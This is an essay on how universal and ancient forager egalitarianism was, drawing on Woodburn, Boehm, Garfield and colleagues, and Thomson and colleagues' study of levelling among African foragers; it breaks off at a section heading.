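# How universal and ancient forager egalitarianism really was

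## The claim that humans evolved among equals

Many anthropologists and evolutionary psychologists hold that for most of human history people lived in small, mobile groups as more or less equals, and that chiefs, nobles and kings came late, mostly after farming began. The fuller version of the claim is that people stayed equal by resisting anyone who tried to give orders or keep more than their share, usually with mockery and occasionally by killing them. Anthropologists call this levelling. If levelling went on for thousands of generations, it may also have shaped the dispositions people inherit today.

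The claim rests on the study of foragers, or hunter-gatherers, who live mainly by hunting, gathering wild plants and fishing. Lee and Daly, in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers*, start from a stricter definition that allows no domesticated plants and no domestic animals except dogs, but they concede that many recent foragers don't meet it because they also garden, herd reindeer or trade forest products for rice. The basic unit in most foraging societies is the band, a nomadic group of fifteen to fifty people. Lee and Daly describe its members as kin, although an evolutionary anthropologist writing in The Conversation reports that most people in a band are unrelated. Band leaders persuade and set an example, but they lack coercive authority, a recognised power to make others obey by force or the threat of it. People who dislike a leader tend to move away.

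Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and practically all of them foraged until about 12,000 years ago, or for about 96 per cent of the species' history. Published estimates vary with the starting point. Lee and Daly give 90 per cent, and Lee (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, gives 95. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides give well over 99, which requires starting more than a million years ago, with ancestors who were not yet *Homo sapiens*. Nearly all of this time falls in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, when the present warm period, the Holocene, began. Most of the argument concerns the last part of the Pleistocene, the Late Pleistocene, which began about 129,000 years ago. There are no written accounts of how those people governed themselves, but anthropologists have a few centuries of reports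 on foragers who survived into recent times. As late as 1500, by Lee and Daly's count, foragers still occupied a third of the globe, including all of Australia and most of North America.

### Man the Hunter and the picture drawn from it

European thinkers had long used foragers as a picture of the original human condition. In the nineteenth century the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan ranked them lowest in a sequence from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. Laws recounts in *Egalitarianism* (2022) that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels took from Morgan's writing on the Iroquois the idea of "primitive communism", an early society with neither accumulated wealth nor hierarchy. Anthropologists later rejected Morgan's sequence but remained interested in foragers as a guide to the past.

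The modern version of the claim goes back to Man the Hunter, a symposium that Richard Lee and Irven DeVore organised at the University of Chicago on 6–8 April 1966. The participants included archaeologists, demographers, physical anthropologists and specialists in kinship, but no foragers. Lee had been working since 1963 with the Ju/'hoansi of the northern Kalahari, whom older books call the !Kung. Writers have since used them more often than any other people as a stand-in for Stone Age humans.

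Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, trace how this view developed. In the opening chapter of the conference volume, Lee and DeVore assumed that foragers live in small groups and "move around a lot". From this they inferred that foragers were egalitarian, lived in small groups (also one of the assumptions), did not hold territories, did not store food, and had such loose ties to any one place that violence stayed low. The reasoning from movement to equality is that people who carry everything they own cannot accumulate much, so nobody gets far ahead in wealth. With no fields or storehouses to tie them down, they can also walk away from a quarrel.

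Later fieldwork and cross-cultural comparison added detail to this sketch. Singh and Glowacki call the result the nomadic-egalitarian model, and they propose replacing it with a diverse histories model, in which Late Pleistocene societies ranged from egalitarian bands to large ranked settlements. According to the nomadic-egalitarian model, people before the Holocene lived in bands of at most several dozen people, within wider language groups of hundreds or a few thousand. The bands moved often and changed their membership. People stored very little, so they shared as insurance against a bad week. Relations were egalitarian, "at least among individuals of similar age and sex", because wealth hardly differed and because gossip, teasing and coordinated violence kept people equal. Cooperation rarely reached beyond the band, and nobody farmed.

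The model has spread well beyond research on the Kalahari. Evolutionary psychologists use the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the conditions to which natural selection adapted the human mind, and Tooby and Cosmides describe those conditions as life in nomadic bands of a few dozen people. Singh and Glowacki find the same view in research on aggression, childcare, leadership, storytelling and warfare, including some of their own, and in widely read histories by Francis Fukuyama and Jared Diamond.

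### Woodburn on food eaten today and food stored for later

The anthropologist James Woodburn argued that small mobile groups' need to travel light, once thought enough to explain their equality, was not the whole explanation. In a 1982 article, which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reprints in long extracts, he pointed out that the most equal foragers frown on accumulating even things that weigh almost nothing, such as beads, arrowheads and arrow poison.

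Woodburn sorted foragers by how long they wait for the return on their work. In an immediate-return system, people eat what they hunt or gather the same day or over the next few days. They do not store food or process it elaborately, and their tools are skilfully made but take little labour to replace. Camp membership changes constantly, individuals choose whom they live and hunt with, and nobody depends on any particular person for food, water or raw materials. People share a great deal without taking on long-term obligations.

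In a delayed-return system people hold rights over assets that pay off later. Woodburn listed four kinds:

- costly equipment such as boats, nets, weirs, pit-traps and beehives, which yields food over months or years
- processed and stored food or materials, usually in fixed dwellings
- wild herds or plants that people have improved by selective culling or tending
- rights that men hold over their female kin, whom they give in marriage to other men

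Delayed returns on labour lead to rank by making people depend on one another. Someone who builds a fish weir needs others to help build it, to respect the claim to the catch and to help defend it. Woodburn thought one person almost never invests the labour, guards the asset and manages the yield alone. The work therefore creates binding ties, and the anthropologist Jerome Lewis concludes that somebody must acquire the authority to allocate the labour and divide the yield. Practically all farming economies and many foraging economies are delayed-return in this sense.

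Woodburn named six societies as immediate-return, among them the Ju/'hoansi, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the Batek of Malaysia. He wrote that people in these societies systematically eliminate differences of wealth, power and status, except those between the sexes. He said his general statements covered only adult men. Large game most threatens this equality, because a few men make most of the kills and could use the meat to win followers. The Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza know how to dry meat into light, storable strips, but their rules deny the hunter an owner's privileges over his kill, and others scorn him if he boasts.

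People who move camp every few weeks can have a delayed-return system, because the fourth kind of asset, control over women's marriages, requires no stored food. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, add that some societies with open access to food control kin marriages or land. They favour a continuum over two categories. Complex foragers are at its far end, living in settled or partly settled societies, usually with stores, large groups and ranks. Lee and Daly give the peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America and the Calusa of Florida as examples. Both had chiefs, commoners and slaves, and lived entirely on wild food.

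### Knauft's curve and Boehm's answer to it

The equality of mobile foragers looks strange when compared with apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas form marked dominance hierarchies, where high-ranking animals take precedence and generally leave more offspring. Most human societies of the past five thousand years have also been hierarchical. Knauft (1991), in *Violence and sociality in human evolution*, combined these facts in a U-shaped curve of hierarchy. The curve starts high, with ape-like ancestors who lived under dominant individuals, then drops to a long period of forager equality. After people domesticated plants and animals, it climbs steeply through chiefdoms, where a privileged few inherit their office, to kingdoms and states.

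Only the final rise in Knauft's U-shaped curve of hierarchy rests on direct historical and archaeological evidence. Knauft based the high starting point on living great apes and the low middle on recent foragers of the simpler type Woodburn described. The curve therefore depends on the assumption that living populations resemble extinct ones.

The curve puzzled the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who asked how a species could lose its innate tendency to hierarchy, perhaps for millions of years, and then recover it within a few thousand. He argued that the tendency never went away. He first published the theory at length in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), an article with replies from other anthropologists, and expanded it in a book six years later.

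Earlier writers had mostly explained equality by what Boehm called automatic levelling. Morton Fried, for instance, argued that a small cooperative group on the move cannot build up much wealth, whatever its members want. Boehm objected that writers had proposed many such causes without arriving at a general theory. Egalitarian peoples include settled gardeners and herders as well as nomads, and no single feature of economy or habitat is common to them all. They do all live in small local groups and dislike being bossed about, and Boehm attributed their equality to this dislike.

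In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) describes conflicting tendencies in human political nature. People like to dominate, resent being dominated, and submit when they see no alternative. Most would give in to a bully if they were alone, but a group is stronger than any bully and can stop one from gaining lasting power if its members agree that bullying is wrong and watch for its first signs. Boehm called such a group a reverse dominance hierarchy, which is still a hierarchy, but one in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". He supported the idea with a wide survey of ethnographies, looking for cases where followers had criticised, disobeyed, deposed or killed overbearing leaders.

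The equals in this theory are a band's "main political actors", usually the adult men who head households. Authority is less restricted within the family. Boehm retells a story about a scientist visiting Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who refused to believe that the Ona, a nomadic foraging people, had no chiefs. An Ona man named Kankoat, too polite to contradict him, said that they had many and that "the men are all captains and all the women are sailors."

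### Being matched in power and being equal

Laws separates traditions that care about equal rights and freedoms from those that care about equal wealth and opportunities. Boehm also contrasts egalitarianism with "actual equality", and he thinks foragers mainly want egalitarianism, in the sense of being free of other people's orders. Both kinds of equality depend on something more basic that can be called rough parity, a balance in which nobody is so strong that the others, alone or together, cannot resist, leave or kill them.

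Woodburn's article describes how easily people could leave a camp. Citing Lee's fieldwork, Woodburn reports that about 13 per cent of the Ju/'hoansi moved permanently to another camp each year, while another 35 per cent divided their time among two or three camps. Men, at least, could also kill easily. In four of the six societies every man had access to hunting weapons, and a Hadza man with a grievance could shoot his enemy asleep in camp or ambush him when he was alone in the bush. Woodburn saw no effective protection against an ambush. Hadza gambling also preserves the balance of power between men. Men in large camps spend more time gambling than getting food, and they stake metal-headed arrows, knives, beads and pipes, but never the hunting bow, which they say is not valuable enough. A man on a losing streak therefore keeps the means to feed and defend himself.

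People can be roughly equal in power but quite unequal in other ways. One hunter may have far more prestige than another, or one family a better claim to a waterhole, though neither the hunter nor the family could force the rest of the camp to do anything. Equal shares are also possible without equal power, since a ruler with an army might live on the same ration as his subjects and still have them at his mercy.

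Parity alone does not produce equality. It gives people the means to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them, but they may not want to or may fail to act together. Parity depends on alliances as well as strength and weapons, because a strong man's victims can match him only if they combine. A review of Boehm's book in American Scientist credits coalitions of subordinates with maintaining parity.

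Theories of human nature use the claim of ancestral equality to explain why people resent bullies and share food with non-relatives, so a mistake in that claim would carry over into those explanations. Some arguments about AI use the narrower idea that our ancestors had roughly equal power. They reason that if human cooperation developed among people who could check one another, it may not extend to an AI system that nobody can resist, leave or shut down.

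### The argument in four premises

Put together, the reasoning from the Kalahari to human nature has four premises.

1. Recent mobile foragers, who live in small camps, move often and store little, are egalitarian.
2. They keep their equality by joint enforcement against anyone who tries to dominate.
3. People in the Pleistocene lived in much the same way.
4. They did so for long enough to shape dispositions that humans still inherit.

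Fieldworkers could check the first two claims by watching and questioning people while such bands remained. The third is an inference, and *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist, 2015) describes how scholars commonly made it. Because strong egalitarianism is common among modern foragers, they assumed that early human ancestors were strongly egalitarian too and that humans evolved in that social setting. Boehm argues that if all foragers who stay nomadic in small bands share the same political ethos, across continents and climates, that ethos is probably old. Lee defends the premise by limiting which foragers he compares with ancient ones. He considers small, mobile, egalitarian foragers the closest match, and he leaves out the mounted buffalo hunters of the Great Plains and the stockaded villages of the Northwest Coast because nothing like them appears in the archaeological record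 before farming.

The fourth premise requires both a length of time and a mechanism. Boehm prefers to date full egalitarianism to about 100,000 years ago, when people already had modern brains. What he calls an extremely conservative estimate dates its beginning to the first realistic cave art. Even that would have given it more than a thousand generations to work, or at least 25,000 years at twenty-five years per generation.

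Boehm argued that genes for altruism could spread in bands that held down would-be rulers and shared large game. In an ape hierarchy, the animals at the top out-reproduce those at the bottom, and selection between members of the same group is strong. Levelling narrows those differences in reproduction, so selection within the group weakens and differences between groups matter more, which favours groups with many generous members. Levelling also restrains free-riders, who eat the common meat but contribute none, so generous people lose less by sharing. Boehm knew that most evolutionary biologists rejected group selection of this strength, and he called this hypothesis the more adventurous part of the book.

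He was more confident about political rebelliousness, the readiness to gang up on a bully. He thought it was added to the old appetite for dominance without replacing it, so even the most egalitarian bands have to keep watch on their best hunters.

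## What equality means and how much of it foragers have

Whether recent mobile foragers are egalitarian depends on what the word means. Anthropologists usually call a society egalitarian if people of the same sex and similar age have equal access to food and other necessities, and any of them with extra power or prestige had to earn it. People do not inherit such advantages and rarely keep them for long. This definition allows a lot of inequality. It also ignores differences between men and women and between old and young, however large they are.

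Writers outside anthropology often have something more demanding in mind. At least four conditions go by the name of equality, and a society can meet one without meeting another:

- Equal outcomes, where people end up with about the same amounts of food, goods or standing. A Benedictine monastery comes close, since the monks hold their goods in common, but they also vow obedience to an abbot.
- Equal access to resources, where nobody needs another person's permission to hunt, gather or drink. Hadza men can all hunt with their own bows, yet a few of them make most of the kills.
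- Personal autonomy, where people decide for themselves where to live, whom to marry and how to spend the day. The Ju/'hoansi value it highly, and some use it to keep their possessions out of sight, so one person can end up with more than another.
- The absence of coercive authority, where leaders can only persuade. The Ona had no chiefs, but Kankoat's joke about captains and sailors implies that Ona women took orders from men.

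Equal outcomes and personal autonomy are hard to combine. Many foragers practise demand sharing, in which food and goods change hands because people ask for or take what others have. Laws points out that owners can refuse, or hide things so that nobody asks. This protects their independence but also allows wealth to build up unnoticed. Societies that anthropologists class together as egalitarian handle this conflict in different ways. In some, according to *The Evolution of Equality*, people enforce egalitarian norms strictly and forcefully, which creates a great deal of social tension.

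### Inequality among people called egalitarian

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, reviewed evidence on foraging and gardening societies that ethnographers have described as egalitarian. They found inequality in seven areas: embodied capital (strength, health and skill), social capital (kin, allies and reputation), leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material capital and land, and reproduction. They concluded that no human society is equal in all seven. But in a passage quoted in The Debrief's *New Study Debunks the Myth of Truly “Egalitarian” Societies in Human History*, they call inequality among many foragers and gardeners "strikingly low" compared with that of herders, farmers and industrial states.

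Strength and hunting skill often affect a man's political influence, his chances of marriage and how many children he has. Some societies with a reputation for equality used to abandon infirm or disabled people. But strength may matter less for leadership than this suggests. In *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, Garfield, Syme and Hagen (2020) searched ethnographies of 59 cultures, mostly non-industrial, for descriptions of leaders. They found physically formidable leaders in roughly 35 per cent of the cultures and knowledgeable or intelligent ones in 81.4 per cent.

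Social capital can also matter more than physical strength. Researchers can measure it with gift games, which show whom people choose to favour. In one population of egalitarian foragers, social capital varied considerably from person to person. People with more of it had larger food-sharing networks and a higher body-mass index, which suggests they were better protected against food shortages. Women with more social capital had more children for their age. Men with more were more likely to have several wives, while their physical attributes did not affect that likelihood. Some evidence suggested that children inherited their parents' social capital.

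Measures of property do not capture differences in the number of wives men have. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* found that foraging populations differ little from one another in wealth inequality but a great deal in polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women. Where older or higher-ranking men take several wives, they can have far more children than other men. Even in societies with strong norms of monogamy, according to The Debrief, people with higher status or special knowledge often have more children. Boehm's explanation of altruism depends on levelling having narrowed the differences in reproduction within a band. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's evidence suggests that levelling did not remove those differences. Boehm's hypothesis could still be right, because it requires only that the gap be much smaller than the one between high- and low-ranking apes, but testing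 it would require measuring the gap.

The Mardu of Australia's Western Desert show how far age can matter among mobile foragers. They live under environmental constraints similar to those of the Ju/'hoansi in the Kalahari. The Ju/'hoansi deal with quarrels largely by moving apart until tempers cool, whereas Mardu men may settle a conflict by a formal duel with spears. Mardu kinship rules govern marriage and access to resources. Men go through elaborate initiations that establish the dominance of elders over youths, and the elders can marry several wives. Living in a desert with few possessions therefore does not by itself make young and old equal. A young man who lives long enough becomes an elder, so some of this inequality evens out over men's lives.

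Inequality between the sexes does not even out in that way. Women in many foraging societies have considerable freedom to move about, choose a husband and decide where to gather, but they differ from men in ritual authority, control over knowledge and exposure to violence. Providing much of the camp's food does not necessarily give women much say in running it. Ju/'hoansi women gather about two-thirds of the diet by the usual estimate, though the figure depends on how one counts.

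Garfield and colleagues examined 1,212 passages about leaders, of which 88.1 per cent described men, 2.5 per cent described women and the rest were not specific to either sex. Of the 30 passages exclusively about female leaders, 63.3 per cent came from gardening societies, which leaves about eleven for foragers, herders and other farmers combined. Ethnographers may have overlooked women who led, but the sex of the ethnographer made little difference to the results. Women appeared as leaders mostly within families and small residential groups. Some studies find that sex no longer strongly predicts leadership once they allow for education, economic specialisation and the size of a person's social network. These studies help to explain why leadership is unequal, but it remains unequal.

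### Leaders who persuade and leaders who compel

In every human society, most people defer, at least in some situations, to others who have more say in what the group does. Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen (2025), in *The Multi-Capital Leadership Theory*, explain this by the problems of living in groups, such as settling disputes and organising joint work. Some people are better placed to solve these problems because they have property, allies, physical strength or knowledge. Supporters of the nomadic-egalitarian model can accept leaders of this kind, but they deny that a band leader could force anyone to obey.

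Garfield, Syme and Hagen surveyed 59 cultures in one of the few attempts to count how often leaders can do so. They used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, and a sample made by picking one well-described culture at random from each of 60 regions of the world. Two of the researchers read every passage on leadership, marked whether it gave evidence for each of 109 features, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Marking no evidence meant only that the passage did not mention the feature.

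They found leaders with coercive authority in 59 per cent of the cultures, and explicit statements that leaders lacked it in 37 per cent. These figures cover foragers, herders, gardeners and farmers together. A culture can count towards both figures, because one passage may describe a war leader and another a village elder.

Foragers stood out on only one of the two measures. Passages about foragers were more likely than others to record that a leader had no coercive authority. But how often passages described leaders with coercive authority did not vary meaningfully by how people got their food, region, kind of group or the leader's sex. Garfield and colleagues take the result as support for Boehm and Woodburn. It does support them, but less than a clear difference between foragers and everyone else on both measures would have. An ethnographer who expects to find a chief is likely to record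 that there isn't one, and may not record the same absence among people with no reputation for equality. "Mbuti" was also among the words that best predicted a passage about leaders without coercive authority, so one of Woodburn's six immediate-return societies contributed to the pattern. The main statistical model adjusted for differences between cultures and between authors, which limits how much a single people could distort the result.

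Leaders can frighten people without soldiers. Trobriand chiefs, who ruled gardeners in Papua New Guinea, could order the district's best sorcerers to kill an offender by black magic. Islanders feared sorcery so much that chiefs seldom needed to punish anyone directly. Of the 1,212 passages, 95 mentioned shamans or leaders with supernatural qualities, and many of these leaders were experienced healers whom people also feared. A foraging band with no chief, in which every man had a bow, could therefore still include somebody the others were afraid to oppose.

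### Measuring wealth and inheritance

Economists usually measure inequality of wealth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. To calculate it, take the difference in wealth between every pair of households, add these differences together, and divide by the number of households times their total wealth:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

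Suppose a camp of four households owns ten cooking pots, divided 1, 2, 3 and 4. The six pairs of households differ by 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1 pots, which adds up to 10. The Gini coefficient is this sum divided by the product of the number of households and the number of pots, so it is 10/40, or 0.25. If three households have one pot each and the fourth has seven, the differences add up to 18 and the coefficient rises to 0.45. If one household has all ten, it reaches 0.75, the highest value possible with four households.

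The first two cases both resemble real foragers. *Wealth, health and inequality in Agta foragers* (2023) reports wealth coefficients for the Agta of the Philippines that average 0.23 and reach 0.44. The coefficients for wealth are 0.64 in the Netherlands, 0.68 in Slovakia and 0.71 in Denmark, so the Agta are far more equal than any of these countries, although they clearly have richer and poorer households. Their average is similar to the income coefficients of the most equal industrial countries, which run from 0.25 to 0.29, but wealth is nearly always more unequal than income, so that comparison understates how equal the Agta are. Their wealth inequality seems to do little harm to health. Among a range of measures for children and adults, the researchers found a strong relationship with only one, a lower red blood cell count where wealth was more unequal.

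How long inequality lasts depends on what parents pass on to their children. Researchers measure this with a coefficient of intergenerational transmission (β), the percentage change in children's wealth associated with a one per cent change in their parents' wealth. If β is 0.2, a family 10 per cent richer than its neighbours will tend to have children about 2 per cent richer than theirs, and grandchildren less than half a per cent richer. If β is 0.6, the children will tend to be about 6 per cent richer and the grandchildren 3 or 4 per cent. Studies of income in modern countries find correlations between parents and children from 0.15 to 0.65, according to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, though advantages may last longer than comparing only two generations suggests.

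In 2009 Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated both inequality and transmission for 21 small-scale societies, past and present. As *The economics of early inequality* describes their method, they divided wealth into three kinds:

- embodied wealth, such as body weight or grip strength
- material wealth, such as land or cattle
- relational wealth, such as the number of a person's exchange partners

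They sorted the societies into foragers, gardeners, herders and plough farmers, and asked ethnographers who knew each society how much each kind of wealth mattered there. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a study that counted only cattle and land would find foragers equal almost by definition.

Inequality and transmission were limited among foragers and gardeners, at about the level of the most equal industrial populations. Both were high among herders and farmers, in some cases higher than in the most unequal industrial economies. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* gives the herders' Gini coefficient as 0.42, plus or minus 0.05. Gardeners matter for the history of hierarchy because they have domesticated plants but are still about as equal as foragers. They have no ploughs or land markets, and land is not scarce. Borgerhoff Mulder's team attributed the differences partly to technology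 and partly to institutions and norms, so the steep climb that Knauft describes after domestication may have depended more on particular kinds of farming than on farming as such.

Several of the same researchers looked more closely at foragers. Smith, Hill and colleagues (2010), in *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers*, measured body weight, hunting success, household goods and exchange partners. Transmission from parents to children was low to moderate, and they found enough inequality to reject the stereotype of foragers as "extreme egalitarians". The Agta study was too imprecise to show how much wealth children inherit. Its estimate of the effect of parents' wealth was −0.115 for women and 0.165 for men, but the 95 per cent interval for men ran from −0.639 to 0.969, which is consistent with almost any amount of inheritance, including none.

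None of these numbers measures power directly. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) treat power and social influence as consequences of unequal wealth that can in turn make the powerful wealthier. This is reasonable for allies and skill, which they count as wealth, but less so for cooking pots, which give their owner little power over neighbours who can borrow one, make do without or move away.

### Defining egalitarian societies by what people can secure

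Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose to call a society egalitarian if social and natural conditions allow most people to get what they need to live on, earn respect and make their own decisions. They avoid defining it by equality because no society is equal in everything. The members of an egalitarian society do not need to care about fairness. They all want food, standing and freedom for themselves, which keeps anyone from getting very far ahead.

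Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden name six ways this happens: demand sharing, pooling risk, lowering people's status, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus and moving away. A person who demands part of a neighbour's kill wants meat, but the demand also makes the camp's shares more equal. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, Hadza players in a sharing game made an equal division only when they had started with less than the others.

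Stibbard-Hawkes draws a milder conclusion than The Debrief's headline, which presents all this as debunking a myth. He told PsyPost, in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, that objections to the "noble savage" have led some researchers, including David Graeber and David Wengrow, to dismiss egalitarian societies entirely. He thinks that goes too far, because sharing does make foragers' shares more equal.

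A fieldworker can apply the new definition without first deciding how much inequality is too much, by finding out whether people are able to get food without a patron, refuse an order or leave a camp. The definition also explains how a people can have great hunters, influential elders and a Gini coefficient of 0.44 and still differ in kind from a chiefdom. Its weak point is the word "most", because a society in which four-fifths of the people lived as they pleased and held the remaining fifth as slaves might qualify. So might one in which nearly all the men but only a minority of the women could secure what the definition requires. Anyone applying it would have to report the results separately for men and women, and for young and old.

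Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) make a related criticism in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary for the same journal. They accept the move away from equality of outcome but argue that people differ in how well they can use the six processes. A mother of small children, a frail man or someone with few relatives may be allowed to leave a camp but unable to do so. Everyone may have a say in a decision by consensus, but the group listens more to some people than to others. Pooling risk works best for people who already have many partners. These disadvantages also interact, so the position of a young woman without kin nearby is not simply the sum of being young, female and without kin.

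Meliou and Ramoglou give no counts of who moves or who is listened to, and they ask future fieldworkers to collect them. Some existing evidence fits their argument. The gift games show that some people have many more friends to call on than others. Ju/'hoansi can go and stay with exchange partners as far as 200 kilometres away, so a person with few partners has fewer places to go after a quarrel.

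### What rough parity needs

Rough parity does not require equal outcomes. A household with seven pots cannot make the others in the camp do anything if they can eat without its help. Access to resources matters much more, because a family that controlled the only water within walking distance could dictate terms to everyone who depended on it. Parity is still possible where families have unequal claims to land, as long as nobody controls something the others need and cannot get elsewhere. Woodburn's observation that no one in an immediate-return society depends on any particular person for food or water is stronger evidence of parity than a low Gini coefficient.

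Personal autonomy is partly a condition of parity and partly a result of it. The freedom to leave is one of the main defences against a bully, and people who can leave or fight back usually run their own lives. But young Mardu men may be as strong and as well armed as the elders who control their initiation, and still submit because they accept the elders' right to ritual knowledge.

Of the four conditions, the absence of coercive authority is the closest to parity, but authority is a right that people recognise, while parity depends on what they are able to do. The Pawnee of the Great Plains had hereditary chiefs with considerable authority. Yet a chief's decisions generally rested on consensus, and the Pawnee thought a jealous or aggressive man unfit for the office. Followers have some hold over a chief who needs their agreement. A sorcerer whom everyone fears, or a violent man with several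 loyal brothers, may be too powerful for his neighbours to control even if he holds no office. Garfield and colleagues' figures on coercive leaders are therefore only indirect evidence of parity.

More direct evidence would show who can leave, who has weapons and who can find allies. Woodburn's is the best evidence of this kind. It supports parity among the men of a few foraging societies but is much weaker for women. A woman who cannot take her children to another camp, and whose husband has the weapons and the support of the other men, does not live in rough parity with him, even if the men are roughly equal to one another.

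## How equality is enforced, and whether people want it

The second premise is that the whole camp acted together to restrain bullies and ambitious men. But a camp might also stay equal without joint action, if people can walk away from a would-be chief or if every man fears his neighbours' arrows.

### Boehm's ladder of sanctions

By the early 1990s several fieldworkers had noticed followers deliberately curbing their leaders. Lee described it among the Ju/'hoansi, and another anthropologist reported something similar among the Cuna, a settled people of Panama. In a 1993 cross-cultural survey, Boehm and colleagues gathered such cases from foragers, gardeners and herders. Boehm included only deliberate levelling. He left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they took for sorcerers, because Knauft did not think the killers were consciously targeting aggressive men.

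The sanctions run from mild to severe. People start with gossip, open criticism and mockery, and then ignore a leader's instructions or do the opposite. If he persists, they may replace him, move away and leave him with nobody to lead, or drive him out. Killing him is the last resort. Thomson and colleagues, summarising Boehm's findings on leaders, report that most of these sanctions demand little of the people who impose them and do not involve physical punishment. Disobedience is easy when a leader can only persuade. Expulsion is harder because most of the camp has to agree to it and the camp loses a hunter.

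A survey designed to find levelling can show that people in many parts of the world know these methods, but not how often they use them or how many ambitious men got their way without an ethnographer noticing. Some of the sanctions also do not require joint action, since one family can desert a leader, or one man can ignore him, without consulting anybody.

### Six mechanisms in four African societies

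Thomson and colleagues tried to be more systematic. They used the same archive of ethnographies that Garfield and colleagues had searched for leaders. The archive's staff label every paragraph by topic, and the team first searched for paragraphs on foragers worldwide under two headings, "prestige and status mobility" and "social stratification". This returned 1,280 paragraphs on 73 cultures. Thomson coded 400 of them and found little mention of egalitarianism, while more of them described some form of hierarchy.

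The search headings probably had a lot to do with this result, which at face value is awkward for anyone who thinks foragers are typically equal. An ethnographer who lives among nobles and slaves will write chapters about their titles, marriages and feasts, and archive staff will file all of it under stratification. An ethnographer whose hosts have no ranks may cover the subject in a sentence. Only 28 of the paragraphs, about 2 per cent, concerned Africa, compared with 3.5 per cent in a second search with broader headings. Counting paragraphs also gives more weight to heavily studied societies, so one people with chiefs can outweigh several without them. The first search shows that the archive holds plenty of material on ranked foragers, but not what share of foraging societies had ranks.

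For the second search, the team chose eleven headings that cover both hierarchy and its absence, including community councils, social control and the accumulation of wealth, and kept only the material on African foragers. This left 666 paragraphs from 73 documents, mostly describing life between 1950 and 1985. Of these, 363 were on the San, the southern African peoples who include the Ju/'hoansi, 211 on the Mbuti, 46 on the Hadza and 46 on the Okiek of Kenya and northern Tanzania. The first three are relatively immediate-return societies, while the Okiek are more delayed-return. The team dropped 123 paragraphs that contained nothing relevant and sorted the other 543 under six mechanisms. A second coder checked a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed with the first coder 81.4 per cent of the time.

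| Percentage of paragraphs mentioning | Mbuti | Hadza | San | Okiek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between camps | 24 | 48 | 30 | 5 |
| Access to resources and roles | 29 | 21 | 41 | 26 |
| Sharing and gifts | 24 | 30 | 36 | 19 |
| Leadership | 28 | 58 | 53 | 72 |
| Decisions and disputes | 46 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Enforcing social norms | 72 | 48 | 45 | 30 |

These percentages reflect what ethnographers chose to write about. The Okiek have the highest figure for leadership although they have the fewest levelling mechanisms. The Hadza column is based on 33 paragraphs. The Mbuti paragraphs come from five documents. The ethnographer Colin Turnbull wrote most of the Mbuti passages that Thomson and colleagues quote, so the 72 per cent may partly reflect his interests.

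The descriptions are more useful than the counts because they show how the mechanisms support one another. Even where everyone can gather food and make tools, people differ in luck and skill. Sharing evens out the effects of those differences, and it also lets the camp punish people by threatening to withhold their share. The Mbuti withhold meat from people who behave badly. Any Mbuti can also stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone in it, and when the Mbuti ridicule someone, they may exaggerate more and more until he laughs too. The Ju/'hoansi use their word for a chief as a term of mockery. A Ju/'hoansi hunter on a good run may stop hunting for a while so that other men can get the attention.

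Thomson and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people in all three immediate-return groups formed "morally unified coalitions" against hierarchical behaviour. Their detailed evidence for this is mainly about the Mbuti and the San, who make group decisions by consensus and jointly shame people who step out of line. The Hadza do occasionally expel troublemakers and rebuff leaders who push too hard, but Woodburn thought they had no procedure for reaching joint decisions. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who co-wrote the study, considers this an overstatement because he has seen Hadza groups deliberate, though he agrees that they have unusually little work to coordinate. Ambitious Hadza men are restrained mostly because other people can move away and other men have poisoned arrows. Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy therefore describes the Mbuti and the San well but fits the Hadza less well,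 even though the Hadza are among the most equal people anyone has studied.

The Okiek complicate the premise in a different way, because they use fewer levelling mechanisms than the other three peoples and still have no chief. They rely on property rights and the threat of compensation. Their lineages hold rights to the honey and other products of particular tracts of forest, and sons inherit beehives and livestock. The paragraphs about them describe trade but no sharing. Leaving is difficult, partly because the Okiek regard a stranger as a potential enemy. Councils of elders and circumcised men settle disputes by fixing compensation, and the respected man who announces a decision cannot command anyone, though council members have more say than other people.

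Thomson and colleagues concede a serious weakness in their choice of societies. Anthropologists built the theory of egalitarian foragers largely on these same peoples, and many of the ethnographers had read one another's work. Ethnographers are also more likely to report levelling when they see it than to report its absence, so the African search is probably biased towards equality, much as the first search was biased towards hierarchy. The study is good evidence that the classic cases work roughly as their ethnographers claimed. It provides little evidence about foragers elsewhere, although the team found many of the same practices among the Batek and the Agta. Agta parents, however, commonly arrange marriages, while the three African groups leave the choice more to the couple.

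### What the Ju/'hoansi criticise one another for

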